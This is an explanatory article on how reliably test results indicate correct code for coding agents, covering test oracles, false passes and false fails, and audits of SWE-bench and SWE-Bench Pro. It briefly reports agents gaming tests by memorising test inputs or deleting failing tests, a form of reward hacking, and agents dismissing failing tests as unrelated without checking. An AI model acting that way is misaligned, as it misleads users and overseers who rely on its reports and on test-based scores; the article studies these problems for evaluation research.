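# How far coding agents can trust test results

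## What does a test result tell a coding agent?

A coding agent is a program, built around a large language model, that writes and changes software. A person gives it a task in ordinary language, such as a bug report, and the agent reads the existing files, edits them, runs commands and decides when the work is finished. Claude Code from Anthropic and Codex from OpenAI are two examples. Agents already write a lot of real code. *FeatureArc* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of 13,000 real working sessions, in 37% of which agents wrote virtually all the code that entered the project.

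Most of what an agent learns about the quality of its own work comes from tests. A test is a short program that runs a piece of software on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected output. The test passes if the two match and fails if they differ, and programmers call these results green and red. A unit test checks one small piece of a program. A test suite is a collection of tests that passes only when every test in it passes.

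### One function and its tests

Suppose an online shop charges for delivery by this rule: orders of 50 euros or more ship free, and smaller orders pay 5 euros. That sentence is the specification, the statement of what the software should do. An agent might turn it into the following function, written in the programming language Python:

```python
def shipping_fee(total):
    if total > 50:
        return 0
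    return 5
```

The top line gives the function a name and an input, the order's total. If the total is above 50, the function returns a fee of 0. Otherwise it returns 5. Two unit tests go with it:

```python
def test_small_order():
    assert shipping_fee(20) == 5

def test_large_order():
    assert shipping_fee(80) == 0
```

The word `assert` means "report a failure unless this is true", and `==` checks whether two values are equal. Both tests pass, but the function is wrong. An order of exactly 50 euros should ship free, and the function charges 5 euros for shipping because the code uses "more than" where the rule requires "at least". Neither test checks an order of exactly 50 euros.

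This is a false pass, where the tests accept wrong code. The opposite error, a false fail, would occur if someone misread the rule and added a test that expects a fee of 5 at exactly 50 euros, because a corrected function would fail that test. We call the chance that wrong code passes p and the chance that correct code fails q.

### The agent's loop

*To Run or Not to Run* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual cycle of an agent that repairs bugs. The agent inspects the code, proposes a patch (a set of edits), runs tests and revises.

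The agent begins with the task and a copy of the project. It searches the files for the code it needs to change, here the line with `total > 50`, and edits it. Then it writes a command to run the tests. The computer executes the command and returns text that shows which tests passed, which failed, any error messages, and the function calls that led to each error. This text becomes part of what the language model reads before its next step, and it is all the agent sees of the run. Based on this text, the agent either edits the code again or submits its patch.

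Lin and colleagues counted these runs in 7,745 public records of agents working on SWE-bench, a benchmark made from real problem reports in open-source projects. The average was 8.8 test runs per task, and averages for individual pairings of agent and model ranged from 2.0 to 18.7. Runs late in a session passed more often than early ones. For one pairing, the pass rate rose from 42% to 72%. Some of that rise presumably comes from successful repairs, but the agent also chooses which tests to run, and Lin and colleagues suggest that it chooses better-targeted tests as it comes to understand the problem.

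Coding agents usually stop working once their tests pass, but they sometimes stop when a test fails. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, ten agents built software features in successive stages. The agent's own final test passed in 73.8% of stages, but only about half of those stages then passed tests that the agent had never seen. In 321 of the 367 stages that ended on a failing test, the agent declared that the failure was unrelated or that it predated the agent's edits. The agent had checked that explanation in 23 of those 321 stages by running the same test on the code it started from.

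It is unclear how much running tests helps a coding agent fix bugs. Lin and colleagues gave three agents the same 200 bugs with and without permission to run tests. For the two commercial agents, Claude Code and Codex, the share of bugs fixed was on average 1.25 percentage points lower without permission, a difference that chance could explain. Each comparison covered only 100 bugs, so the study could have missed a real benefit of a few points, and the models (Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2) are no longer the newest. When the commercial agents failed to fix a bug, 81–100% of their patches had still passed the checks the agent chose to run. If wrong patches pass these checks as right ones do, a pass gives the agent no reason to revise.

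### Where a pass counts as truth

The decision to stop is one of four points at which people and programs treat a pass as proof that code is correct.

Test results are also used to train coding agents. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a program scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Tests are an easy way to produce those scores. *ExecCritic* (2026) uses test results both to guide repairs and to train the repair agent. One agent writes a fixed set of tests for a bug, and the repair agent writes a patch, sees how it does on those tests, and may revise it up to five times. The repair agent's reward in training depends on whether the patch is valid, whether it passes the first agent's tests, whether it passes the benchmark's official tests, and whether it succeeded immediately or after revision. The official results therefore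 affect what the repair agent learns, even though it never sees them while it works.

Benchmarks use test results to score coding agents. SWE-bench applies an agent's patch to a clean copy of the project and runs tests selected for that problem. If they all pass, the problem counts as solved. Wang and colleagues use two kinds of test that are common in such benchmarks. A fail-to-pass test fails on the old code and passes on the reference solution, so it checks the new behaviour. A pass-to-pass test passes on both, so it checks that existing behaviour still works. For the shipping function, a test that expects a fee of 0 at 50 euros would be fail-to-pass, while the tests at 20 and 80 euros are pass-to-pass.

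The same code can pass some tests and fail others. Wang and colleagues tested the whole feature in 273 runs where an agent had passed the tests for the feature's last stage, and the finished code failed in 69 of them.

The remaining point is the merge, when a change enters the shared version of a project that other people build on or use. Many teams have a server run the test suite on every proposed change and look for green checks before they merge. Sion and April (2026), in *Who Verifies the Builder?*, observe that in a typical agent workflow, the agent that writes the code also writes the tests, chooses the expected outputs and interprets the failures. The green checks then depend on the judgment of the same agent whose work they are supposed to verify. Sion and April add that people cannot read the code line by line as fast as agents produce it, so the decision to merge depends more on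 the checks.

The harm from a false pass depends on how the test result is used. If it leads an agent to stop too early, the result is one bad patch. If a benchmark accepts the patch, the agent looks more capable than it is, and merging the patch passes the fault on to users. In training, the effect lasts beyond the task because the model becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned the reward.

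### The oracle problem

In `assert shipping_fee(20) == 5`, the number 20 is the input. The comparison with 5 is the test oracle, the part that determines whether the observed behaviour is acceptable. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey by Barr, Harman and colleagues of research from 1978 to 2012, traces the term to 1978 work by the computer scientist William Howden. In 1981, Howden wrote that testing needs an "external mechanism" for checking output, such as tables, values calculated by hand, simulated results or informal descriptions of the design. The software tester Michael Bolton quotes and disputes this passage in a blog post on DevelopSense.

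Somebody has to supply that mechanism, which is difficult. A computer can generate thousands of inputs for `shipping_fee` in a second, but each one is useless as a test until something determines the right fee. Barr and colleagues define the test oracle problem as the challenge of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input, and they regard it as a bottleneck in automating tests. Elaine Weyuker, another early researcher in the field, described the extreme case of programs that people write to find an answer they don't already know. She also noticed that a tester can often tell that a result is wrong without knowing the right one. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so a program that computes one as 4.2 has a fault. A shipping fee of −3 euros is also plainly wrong.

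Barr and colleagues sort the sources of oracles into four groups.

A specified oracle comes from a formal statement of the intended behaviour, precise enough for a machine to check. For the shop, it could be the condition that the fee is 0 when the total is at least 50 and 5 otherwise. Such an oracle covers every input, but most software has no formal specification, and existing ones often leave out detail or go out of date.

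A derived oracle checks a program's output against something other than a specification. It can compare the output with that of the program's previous version, assuming the earlier behavior was right, or with that of a second program written independently for the same purpose. It can also check a relation that should hold between several runs, for example that the shipping fee never rises as the order grows. Oracles can be derived from documentation too, but its ambiguity makes this hard to automate.

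Implicit oracles rely on general knowledge about software. A crash or freeze is nearly always a fault, and detecting one doesn't require knowing what the program is for. These oracles are therefore easy to use on many kinds of programs, but they miss most incorrect results, such as those of the faulty shipping function, which never crashes on any order total.

When none of these is available, a person must judge the output. This human oracle can draw on unwritten expectations and knowledge of the field, but is slow and expensive. Much of the research that Barr and colleagues review is only about reducing how much a person has to check.

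For that last group, a coding agent can take over the job of the human oracle, because it will write an expected value for any input on request with almost no effort. That value may still be wrong. Sion and April point out that if a builder misreads the specification, its code and its tests may share the misreading and agree with each other. An agent that takes "50 euros or more" to mean "more than 50" will write `total > 50` and may then add a test that expects a fee of 5 at exactly 50. All the tests then pass, even though the shop overcharges customers whose orders total exactly 50 euros.

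### Soundness and completeness

Barr and colleagues define the ways an oracle can err by comparing it with an imaginary "ground truth" oracle, G, which gives the right answer for every possible observation of the program. Nobody can know G's answers except in the most trivial cases, but G provides a standard for defining the quality of a real oracle, D. Let a stand for one test episode, which consists of what the tester does to the program and what the tester then observes. D(a) means that the real oracle accepts the episode, G(a) means that the episode is correct, and the arrow means "implies".

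- Soundness: D(a) ⇒ G(a). Whatever the oracle accepts is correct.
- Completeness: G(a) ⇒ D(a). Whatever is correct, the oracle accepts.

An unsound oracle produces false passes, and an incomplete oracle produces false fails. Barr and colleagues note that in general an oracle cannot be both sound and complete.

*Programs, Tests, and Oracles* (Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl, 2011) gives examples of each defect. An oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ is incomplete if the program returns 1.3334 and that is accurate enough for its purpose, because the oracle rejects a correct result. An oracle that examines only some of a program's outputs is unsound, because it misses any error in the others. If `shipping_fee` also printed a receipt, the two tests above would pass even if the receipt were wrong. The paper remarks that testers mostly design their oracles to be complete, and that oracles in practice are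 rarely sound. Where that is true, a coding agent has more reason to trust a fail than a pass.

These definitions apply to one episode at a time, but an agent needs to know whether the whole program is correct. The shipping tests at 20 and 80 check for the right fees, and the function returns them. The false pass arises because a program can be correct on every tested input and still be wrong on an untested one. As a single oracle that accepts or rejects programs, the suite is therefore unsound, even though each of its tests is correct.

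Programmers call a test suite incomplete when it has too few tests, but as Barr and colleagues use the terms, a shortage of tests reduces soundness and doesn't affect completeness. "Positive" and "negative" are also easy to misread, so "false pass" and "false fail" are clearer. *OASIs*, by Jahangirova, Clark and colleagues, describes a tool that looks for an oracle's false positives by generating new test cases and for its false negatives by planting faults in the program. There, a positive is an alarm, so a false positive is a false fail, but someone who thinks of a pass as the positive outcome would read it as a false pass.

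Bolton draws a more general conclusion from the fallibility of oracles: a test can show that a program has a problem, but no number of passes can show that it has none. He therefore defines an oracle as a means of recognising a problem, and drops the word "correct". His logic is hard to dispute, but it does not settle what an agent should do. The agent has to stop at some point, and a pass may still change the odds that the program is correct, by an amount that depends on p and q.

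### Visible tests, hidden tests and the evaluation gap

One way to find out how far passes overstate correctness is to keep some tests back. Visible tests are those the agent can read or run while it works, including any that it writes itself. Hidden tests check the same specification, but the agent never sees them. Sion and April define the evaluation gap as the difference between the two pass rates over a set of tasks:

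evaluation gap = Pr[P passes the visible tests] − Pr[P passes the hidden tests]

Here P is the program the agent writes for a task, and Pr is the probability, estimated in practice by the share of programs. If an agent writes 100 programs, of which 90 pass their visible tests and 65 pass the hidden ones, the gap is 0.90 − 0.65 = 0.25, or 25 percentage points.

The gap is a difference between two totals, so it can hide part of the disagreement between the visible and hidden tests. The 25 points might be 28 programs that pass the visible tests and fail the hidden ones, minus 3 that do the reverse. In Wang and colleagues' data, if the agents' own tests count as the visible ones, 73.8% of stages passed the visible tests and 50.4% passed the hidden tests of new behaviour, a gap of 23.4 points. But about 35% of stages ended with the agent's own tests passing and failed the hidden tests, while some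 11% passed the hidden tests without ending that way.

A positive gap also doesn't show that an agent cheated, because the visible tests may have been easier. The code can still be wrong when the gap is zero, since hidden tests are also only a sample of the specification. If neither set includes an order of exactly 50 euros, the faulty shipping function passes both and adds nothing to the gap.

### How a result can mislead

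Five different causes can separate a test result from the truth about the code.

The most commonly pictured problem is an incomplete test suite, which omits the case where the code goes wrong. It can hide later bugs as well as current ones. Sion and April stress that a builder may implement a specification correctly but test only the parts it had in mind. The untested parts work at first, but no test shows that they do, and the suite will still pass if a later edit breaks them.

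Tests can also be wrong. They may check for a mistaken value or for something the specification never asked for, such as a particular wording of an error message. This usually causes a false fail, although code that shares the mistake will pass. Carefully built benchmarks can have this problem too. Wang and colleagues started with 100 candidate tasks and removed five because the tests required behaviour that the specification did not mention, and another because its test suite was defective.

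A flaky test can pass on one run and fail on another, even though the code hasn't changed. If the shop waived its fee at weekends, and the test took the date from the computer's clock, `test_small_order` would pass on Friday and fail on Saturday. Timing, network connections and test order can also make a test flaky. A flaky test can pass when the code is wrong or fail when it is right, and a single run doesn't show an agent that the next might differ.

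Test gaming means making the tests pass without doing what the task asked. Sion and April list examples from earlier experiments in which agents wrote programs that memorised the test inputs, or deleted tests that would have failed. In training, this is a form of reward hacking, which means raising a reward without achieving what it was meant to measure. Gaming exploits the same gaps in the tests that honest mistakes slip through by accident. Many more programs pass a given set of tests than satisfy the specification, and a reward based on those tests gives the agent no reason to prefer the correct ones. A value of p measured on honest mistakes may therefore be far too low for code from an agent that has learned to game the tests.

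Finally, an attacker can fake a test result. The agent reads the result as text, and that text depends on files that other people may be able to change: the tests, the tools that run them, and software the project downloads. Anyone who controls one of these may be able to make a failure look like a pass, or report a nonexistent fault so that the agent changes working code. Adding more tests does not help if the attacker controls how their results are reported.

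## How often do tests pass wrong code or reject correct code?

To measure either error, researchers must determine whether the code is correct by some means other than the tests. They have done this most often for automatic bug repair, where the patches and the tests used to check them are often public. The results depend heavily on who or what wrote the code, and the worst result predates coding agents.

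### GenProg and Kali

GenProg was a prominent bug-repair program from before language models could write code. It started with a faulty program and a test suite with at least one test that exposed the fault. It generated many edited versions of the program, kept the ones that passed more tests, and accepted a version once it passed them all. Its developers reported repairs for 55 of 105 bugs in real software.

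In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) reran GenProg's 414 published patches and compared the outputs with the correct ones. Only 110 patches gave the correct output on the test suite's inputs. The other 304 had passed because the tests used "weak proxies", checks on something easier to inspect than the output. The usual proxy was the exit code, which is 0 when a program reports no error. For libtiff, an image-file library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the exit code was 0, so a patched version could produce a ruined image and still pass. Of the 155 libtiff patches, 137 passed without producing the correct output.

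The script that ran the tests for the programming language PHP was itself written in PHP, and GenProg ran it on the patched copy of PHP. If the patch made the script crash, the crash could count as a pass.

Of the 110 patches that passed their tests, 5 were correct, and those 5 fixed 2 of the 105 bugs. 104 of the 110 amounted to deleting functionality, by removing a line or block of code or making a function stop early. Typically, one test exposed a bug in a feature that no other test used, so removing the feature made the whole suite pass. One bug in libtiff was a badly written check for numbers too large to store. GenProg removed the check, which reopened a known security hole.

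Qi and colleagues built a system called Kali to see how far deleting code could go as a repair strategy. Kali can only delete a line or block, force a condition to be always true or always false, or insert an early return. On the same 105 bugs, with repaired test scripts, it found passing patches for 27 and correct patches for 3, while GenProg found passing patches for 18 and correct patches for 2. Since a system that does little but remove code did at least as well as GenProg, these scores are weak evidence that a system can repair bugs.

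Running a trivial agent is an easy way to check a benchmark. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tried this on the airline tasks of τ-bench, which tests customer-service agents. Some of those tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes, and on these the grader passes an agent that changes nothing. An agent that only returned empty answers passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat one built on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues assessed ten popular agent benchmarks and found seven in which a pass did not reliably mean the agent had succeeded.

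Better tests did not help GenProg find correct patches. Qi and colleagues added tests that exposed each wrong patch and ran GenProg again. It produced 13 new patches for two of the bugs, all wrong. After they added two more tests, it produced none. They suggest that GenProg's possible edits included few correct repairs, or that its search was too inefficient to find them.

About 95% of GenProg's passing patches were wrong. That figure depends both on p, the share of wrong patches that pass, and on how often the builder is right. If a builder almost never writes a correct patch, most of its passing patches will be wrong, even with fairly good tests. Most later audits also start from passing patches, so they too report the share of passes that are wrong, rather than p.

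### Wrong patches that pass SWE-bench

SWE-bench contains 2,294 problem reports from 12 Python projects. The hidden tests for each problem come from the code change that the project's developers made to fix it. In 2024 OpenAI had 93 software developers screen a large sample of the tasks and published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, which most later audits use.

In 2024, when the best agents solved about 22% of the full benchmark, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues published an early audit, *SWE-Bench+*. They compared 251 passing patches from SWE-agent running on GPT-4 with the developers' own fixes. They judged that 78 (31%) were wrong, incomplete or made in the wrong place, and had passed because the tests were weak. For another 82 (33%), the problem report or its comments already contained the solution. Counting only the remaining 91 patches reduced the agent's score from 12.47% to 3.97%.

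Weak tests explain less than half of that fall. A patch copied from the problem report may be correct and therefore not a false pass, although it is little evidence of the agent's skill. Removing only the 78 patches that Aleithan and colleagues blamed on weak tests would have left the score at about 9%.

Some false passes are easy to find because the project already has a test that would catch them. SWE-bench grades a patch by running only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on three agents' passing patches for SWE-bench Verified. On average, 7.8% of these patches failed, which lowered the agents' scores by 4.5 percentage points. A coding agent that runs only the tests nearest its edit can miss the same kind of fault.

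Wang, Pradel and Liu then looked for wrong patches that also pass the developers' full test suite. They built PatchDiff, a tool that uses a language model to write a test that passes with the agent's patch and fails with the developers' fix, or the reverse. In one case, the mathematics library SymPy wrongly raised an error about imaginary coordinates under a certain setting. The agent's patch switched the check off under that setting, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. GenProg also made a test pass by deleting a check. From a sample they inspected by hand, the researchers estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

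Adding new tests to the benchmark reveals more wrong patches. *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write extra tests for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task subset of SWE-bench. One task was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library seaborn handle missing data. The original test only covered values missing from both inputs at once. An agent's patch passed that test but stopped with an error when only one input had missing values, which a new test caught.

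UTBoost (Yu, Zhu and colleagues) found 36 tasks with too few tests in SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified. On those tasks, added tests showed that 28.4% of the passing patches in Lite and 15.7% in Verified were wrong. These percentages are not error rates for the whole benchmarks. The study also found that the program that reads the test logs sometimes read a line of explanation as a test name, or missed a test whose name ran over two lines, and so graded some patches on the wrong evidence. Counting both causes, the study found 345 wrong patches that the two benchmarks had recorded as passes.

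Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) used a more aggressive method in *SWE-ABS* and found a higher figure. They wrote tests for code that the existing tests never reached. They also generated plausible but wrong patches and wrote tests to reject them. This is a form of mutation testing, in which researchers plant faults in code to see whether the tests detect them. They strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the previously passing patches from the 30 leading agents, and the top agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%.

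That fall gives a rough estimate of p. The top agent passed 394 of the 500 tasks under the old tests and 311 under the new ones. If the new tests are right and every patch the old tests rejected was wrong, the agent wrote 189 wrong patches, and the old tests passed 83 of them. That makes p about 44%, although only 21% of the agent's passes under the old tests were wrong. The same tests would probably catch a larger share of a weaker agent's wrong patches, because a strong agent's wrong patches are presumably close to correct.

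### New tests that copy one solution

The estimate also depends on whether the new tests are correct. A language model can easily write test inputs, but each input needs an expected output, and the developers' fix, known as the reference patch, is a convenient source. UTBoost uses it by running the same tests on the reference patch and the agent's patch, then flagging any task where the results differ. This is a derived oracle, and it assumes that every correct patch behaves as the reference does.

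The assumption fails wherever the specification leaves something open. Suppose the shop's developers repair `shipping_fee` by changing `>` to `>=`. Their version returns a fee of 5 euros for a total of −10, which might represent a refund. Another programmer makes the same change but also has the function report an error for negative totals. The shipping rule doesn't mention refunds, so both versions are correct. A test generator that copies its expected values from the developers' version may write `assert shipping_fee(-10) == 5`, which the other programmer's correct code would fail.

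PatchDiff found that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from the reference. Wang, Pradel and Liu inspected 77 of those patches and judged only 28.6% of them certainly wrong. Some of the problem reports were too vague to settle which behaviour was right. A grader that failed every patch that differed from the reference would therefore remove a moderate number of false passes but add a possibly larger number of false fails. Aleithan and colleagues also classed 15 of their 251 patches as more thorough than the developers' fix, and a test based on that fix could reject such a patch.

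UTBoost deals with this through human review. When the agent's patch and the reference patch gave different results, two researchers with experience in software testing read both patches and the test, then decided whether the original tests had missed something. This makes the count of 345 wrong patches more credible than a raw count of differences, but it loses much of the speed of automatic test writing.

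### What project maintainers accept

Maintainers, who decide what enters a project, can judge a patch without requiring it to match a reference solution. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, asked four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches written by five models. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 had failed. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

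The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency among reviewers. To measure that inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had merged years before. The maintainers accepted only 68% of those, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%. After this adjustment, the benchmark's scores were still about 24 percentage points higher on average than the maintainers' acceptance rates.

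Maintainers rejected some patches because they didn't solve the problem or broke other code, but they rejected others for style or for ignoring the project's conventions. Code rejected for those reasons can still meet the specification, so the rejections don't show that half of all passes were false. The agents also had only one attempt and couldn't respond to comments, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. The higher rejection rate is still the relevant one for deciding whether to merge, since passing the tests doesn't show that other people can maintain the code.

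### Correct patches that fail

Showing that a test rejects correct code is harder than showing that it passes wrong code. One wrong patch that passes shows that the test is too weak, but a patch that fails may be wrong itself. Someone has to compare the test with the specification and decide whether the test requires more than the specification does.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that the model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in the tests or the problem description of 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the tests required implementation details that the description never mentioned. One task was to make pylint, a tool that checks Python code, show type information in its diagrams. The tests imported `get_annotation`,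 a function the developers had created in their own fix, so any solution that gave the function another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for functionality that the description didn't mention. One of these tasks described a single bug, but the tests covered three, because the developers had fixed all three in the same change.

The 59.4% applies to hard tasks that OpenAI selected for their failures. It comes to 82 tasks, or about 16% of the 500, and doesn't cover the tasks that OpenAI didn't review.

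When tests are over-strict, a model can also pass because it saw the original fix in training, while an equally skilled model without that memory fails. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks rated in the audit as almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task did not clearly ask for. The model's written reasoning showed that it remembered the name from the release notes of Django, the web framework used in the task.

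Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, searched all of SWE-bench Verified for over-strict tests. Two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, read each task's description and tests and judged whether the tests would reject a reasonable, correct fix. A task counted as over-strict only if both models judged that they would. On tasks already labelled using other evidence, this method caught 89% of the over-strict ones and wrongly flagged 4% of the others. Across all 500 tasks, it flagged 117, or 23%. One flagged task was to stop a Django date field from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. Its test required the field to return exactly the text "0-0-0", which does not appear in the task description.

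The 30 leading entries on the benchmark solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. Flagged tasks might be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the tests' over-strict requirements. They then reran 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests of the new behaviour, and 61% passed the loosened tests.

Some of those patches are probably wrong, because loosening a test can also remove a requirement that matters. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu made the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Of the few they inspected, most fixed the reported case but missed a related one. One of the loosened tests for flagged tasks would also accept a plainly wrong file path. Loosening tests removes false fails but lets in false passes, which is the opposite risk from adding tests that copy a reference.

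The same data give a rough upper limit for q, the share of correct patches that the tests reject. The average leading entry passed about 373 of the 500 tasks, and the loosened tests would add a median of 45. If all 418 patches were correct, the original tests rejected 45 of them, or about 11%. If a fifth of the 373 passing patches were wrong, as SWE-ABS suggests, the figure rises to about 13%. Even so, the tests seem much more likely to pass a strong agent's wrong patch than to reject its correct one.

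For such an agent, a failed test can still be doubtful evidence. Excluding 87 borderline tasks on which the two judges disagreed, the leading entries had 3,246 failed patches, and 1,331 of them passed the loosened tests. As many as 41% of these failures may therefore have been false. By contrast, METR's maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 tasks and found only one task where the tests had rejected a valid patch. That sample is small, and it came from older agents, which often failed because their patches were wrong. As agents improve, they solve more of the tasks with fair tests, so tasks with faulty tests make up a larger share of the remaining failures.

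### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

*SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) was meant to prevent many of these false fails. Each task came with a list of requirements written by people, based partly on what the tests check. If a test relied on the name of a new function or class, the task stated that name. Reviewers removed tests that were irrelevant or too broad, and the team ran the developers' solution several times to exclude tests with unstable results. The tasks are also larger than those in SWE-bench, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files.

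In February 2026 OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as the replacement for SWE-bench Verified, but it withdrew that advice in July. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks. The leading models' pass rate on those tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

An automatic filter analyzed the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. OpenAI then reviewed those tasks in two separate ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the surrounding code, which helped them distinguish real gaps in the instructions from gaps a programmer could fill by following the project's conventions. A researcher made the final decisions and judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other review, five experienced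 engineers examined each task and formed their own opinions before reading the automatic analysis. They judged 249 tasks broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken.

OpenAI sorted the faults into four main kinds:

- Overly strict tests require details of implementation that the prompt doesn't specify, so they fail correct code.
- Underspecified prompts leave out requirements that the hidden tests enforce and that a programmer could not reasonably infer.
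- Low-coverage tests check too little of the requested feature, so they pass incomplete code.
- Misleading prompts point the model towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests.

In one task with a misleading prompt, the model had to write entries from a table of contents as lines of text. The prompt specified the output down to the spacing, and its example line began with one space before a vertical bar. The hidden tests expected two spaces, so a model could pass only by disobeying the prompt.

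Three of the four kinds mainly cause false fails. The two reviews differed most on low-coverage tests, which cause false passes. The engineers chose low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks the filter had not flagged, so the true share of broken tasks could be higher than 30%.

Two other audits produced similar figures by different methods. Aggarwal and Hu's pair of models flagged 35% of the same 731 tasks as over-strict, but the false-alarm rate on SWE-Bench Pro could not be measured because the researchers had no tasks from it that were known to be sound. Datacurve, which makes the rival benchmark DeepSWE, had ten model configurations attempt 30 randomly chosen tasks three times, according to ProPakistani (2026). VentureBeat reported that SWE-Bench Pro's graders gave the wrong verdict in about a third of the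 attempts Datacurve reviewed. Datacurve had a commercial interest in that finding, but its result is close to OpenAI's.

### Repaired benchmarks

In October 2026 researchers at Scale AI, the company that created SWE-Bench Pro, and at Reflection AI released a repaired version. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, which left 642. They sorted the 480 affected tasks by main fault:

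| Main fault | Usual effect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading program or computer setup | False fail | 228 | 19 |
| Requirement missing from the instructions | False fail | 119 | 22 |
| Too few or badly aimed tests | False pass | 1 | 33 |
| Solution given away in the instructions | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Instructions contradict the tests | False fail | 10 | 5 |
| Other | Varies | 15 | 6 |

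The largest group of false failures has little to do with what the tests check. In some tasks, the grading program ran the project's entire test suite and ran out of memory or time. In others, it parsed the log incorrectly or counted unrelated failures against the patch. One fault occurred when an agent correctly updated a sample file that the hidden tests also needed to change. The two edits conflicted, so the tests could not start and the grader recorded a fail. This fault caused 44 failed runs across two models, and none after the repair. An agent that sees only the word "failed" cannot distinguish such a result from a bug in its code.

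When the instructions were at fault, Dan and colleagues rewrote them and left the tests alone, because a looser test would measure something else. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the developers' solution, then wrote code from the new instructions. Dan and colleagues kept the new instructions only if that code passed the hidden tests. For example, one task was to list the applications installed on a Mac. Its hidden test required the name "Sample", but the old instructions led agents to report "Sample.app". No agent had solved the task before the rewrite. After an instruction to drop the ".app" ending was added, all five systems in that comparison solved it.

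SWE-Bench Pro Verified, a separate repair from September 2026, changed 102 tasks. Aggarwal and Hu report that 75 of those changes dealt with overly narrow tests. Its makers checked the changes with trial runs by models, according to Dan and colleagues, whose own project used engineers.

On V2, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems solved 87.2%. On a subset of 51 hard tasks, scores ranged from 52.9% to 98.0%. Most of strong agents' remaining failures on the old version therefore came from flaws in the benchmark. Part of the rise in scores may have other causes, since the rewritten instructions give agents more detail about what the tests check, and models may have memorized fixes that were public before their training. V2 also grades each patch in a fresh copy of the project, so an agent can't pass by tampering with its environment.

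The repair did more to remove false fails than false passes. Dan and colleagues looked for faulty tasks partly by studying runs that failed, but they did no comparable search of runs that passed. When they found weak tests, they nearly always discarded the task instead of writing better tests. Weak tests that they missed are still in the benchmark, so some of the patches behind the 99.4% may be wrong.

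## How good are the tests that agents write themselves?

The tests in SWE-bench come from developers who knew what they wanted their software to do. An agent building a new feature often has no such tests and writes its own. Sion and April warn that these tests can mislead even when the agent isn't trying to game them, because the code and the tests may reflect the same misreading, or the tests may cover only the cases the agent thought of.

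### Code and tests that share a misreading

Suppose the online shop introduces discount vouchers, with this rule: shipping is free when the customer pays 50 euros or more for the goods. An agent takes this to mean the price before the discount and writes:

```python
def total_to_pay(goods, discount):
    fee = shipping_fee(goods)
    return goods - discount + fee
```

Suppose `shipping_fee` now handles an order of exactly 50 euros correctly. The mistake is in the second line, which should use `goods - discount`, the amount the customer pays for the goods. The agent then writes three tests and works out the expected totals from its own reading of the rule.

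| Goods | Discount | Correct total | Code returns | Agent's test expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| 40 | 5 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 60 | 15 | 50 | 45 | 45 |

All three tests pass, even though the function is wrong. In the last row, the customer pays 45 euros for the goods and owes 5 euros for shipping, which the shop never collects. If somebody later corrects the function, it will return 50 and the third test will fail.

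More tests from the same agent would not help. The two readings give different totals only when a discount lowers an order from 50 euros or more to below 50, and the agent will expect the wrong total for every such order. A separate test writer might read the rule differently, which is the main reason to use one.

Suppose the agent had read the rule correctly and written `shipping_fee(goods - discount)`, but had tested only the first two orders in the table. The code would be right and the tests would pass, but they would still pass if a later edit changed the line to `shipping_fee(goods)`.

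Cai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?*, designed an experiment that can detect when a model's code and tests share the same misreading. They used 832 bugs from Defects4J, a public collection of faults in Java projects with the developers' fixes. For each bug, a model wrote a patch and then extra tests to expose the bug. The researchers ran every test on the faulty program, the developers' fix and the model's patch. If a test passes on the model's patch but fails on the developers' fix, the model has written both its patch and its test for behaviour that the developers did not intend.

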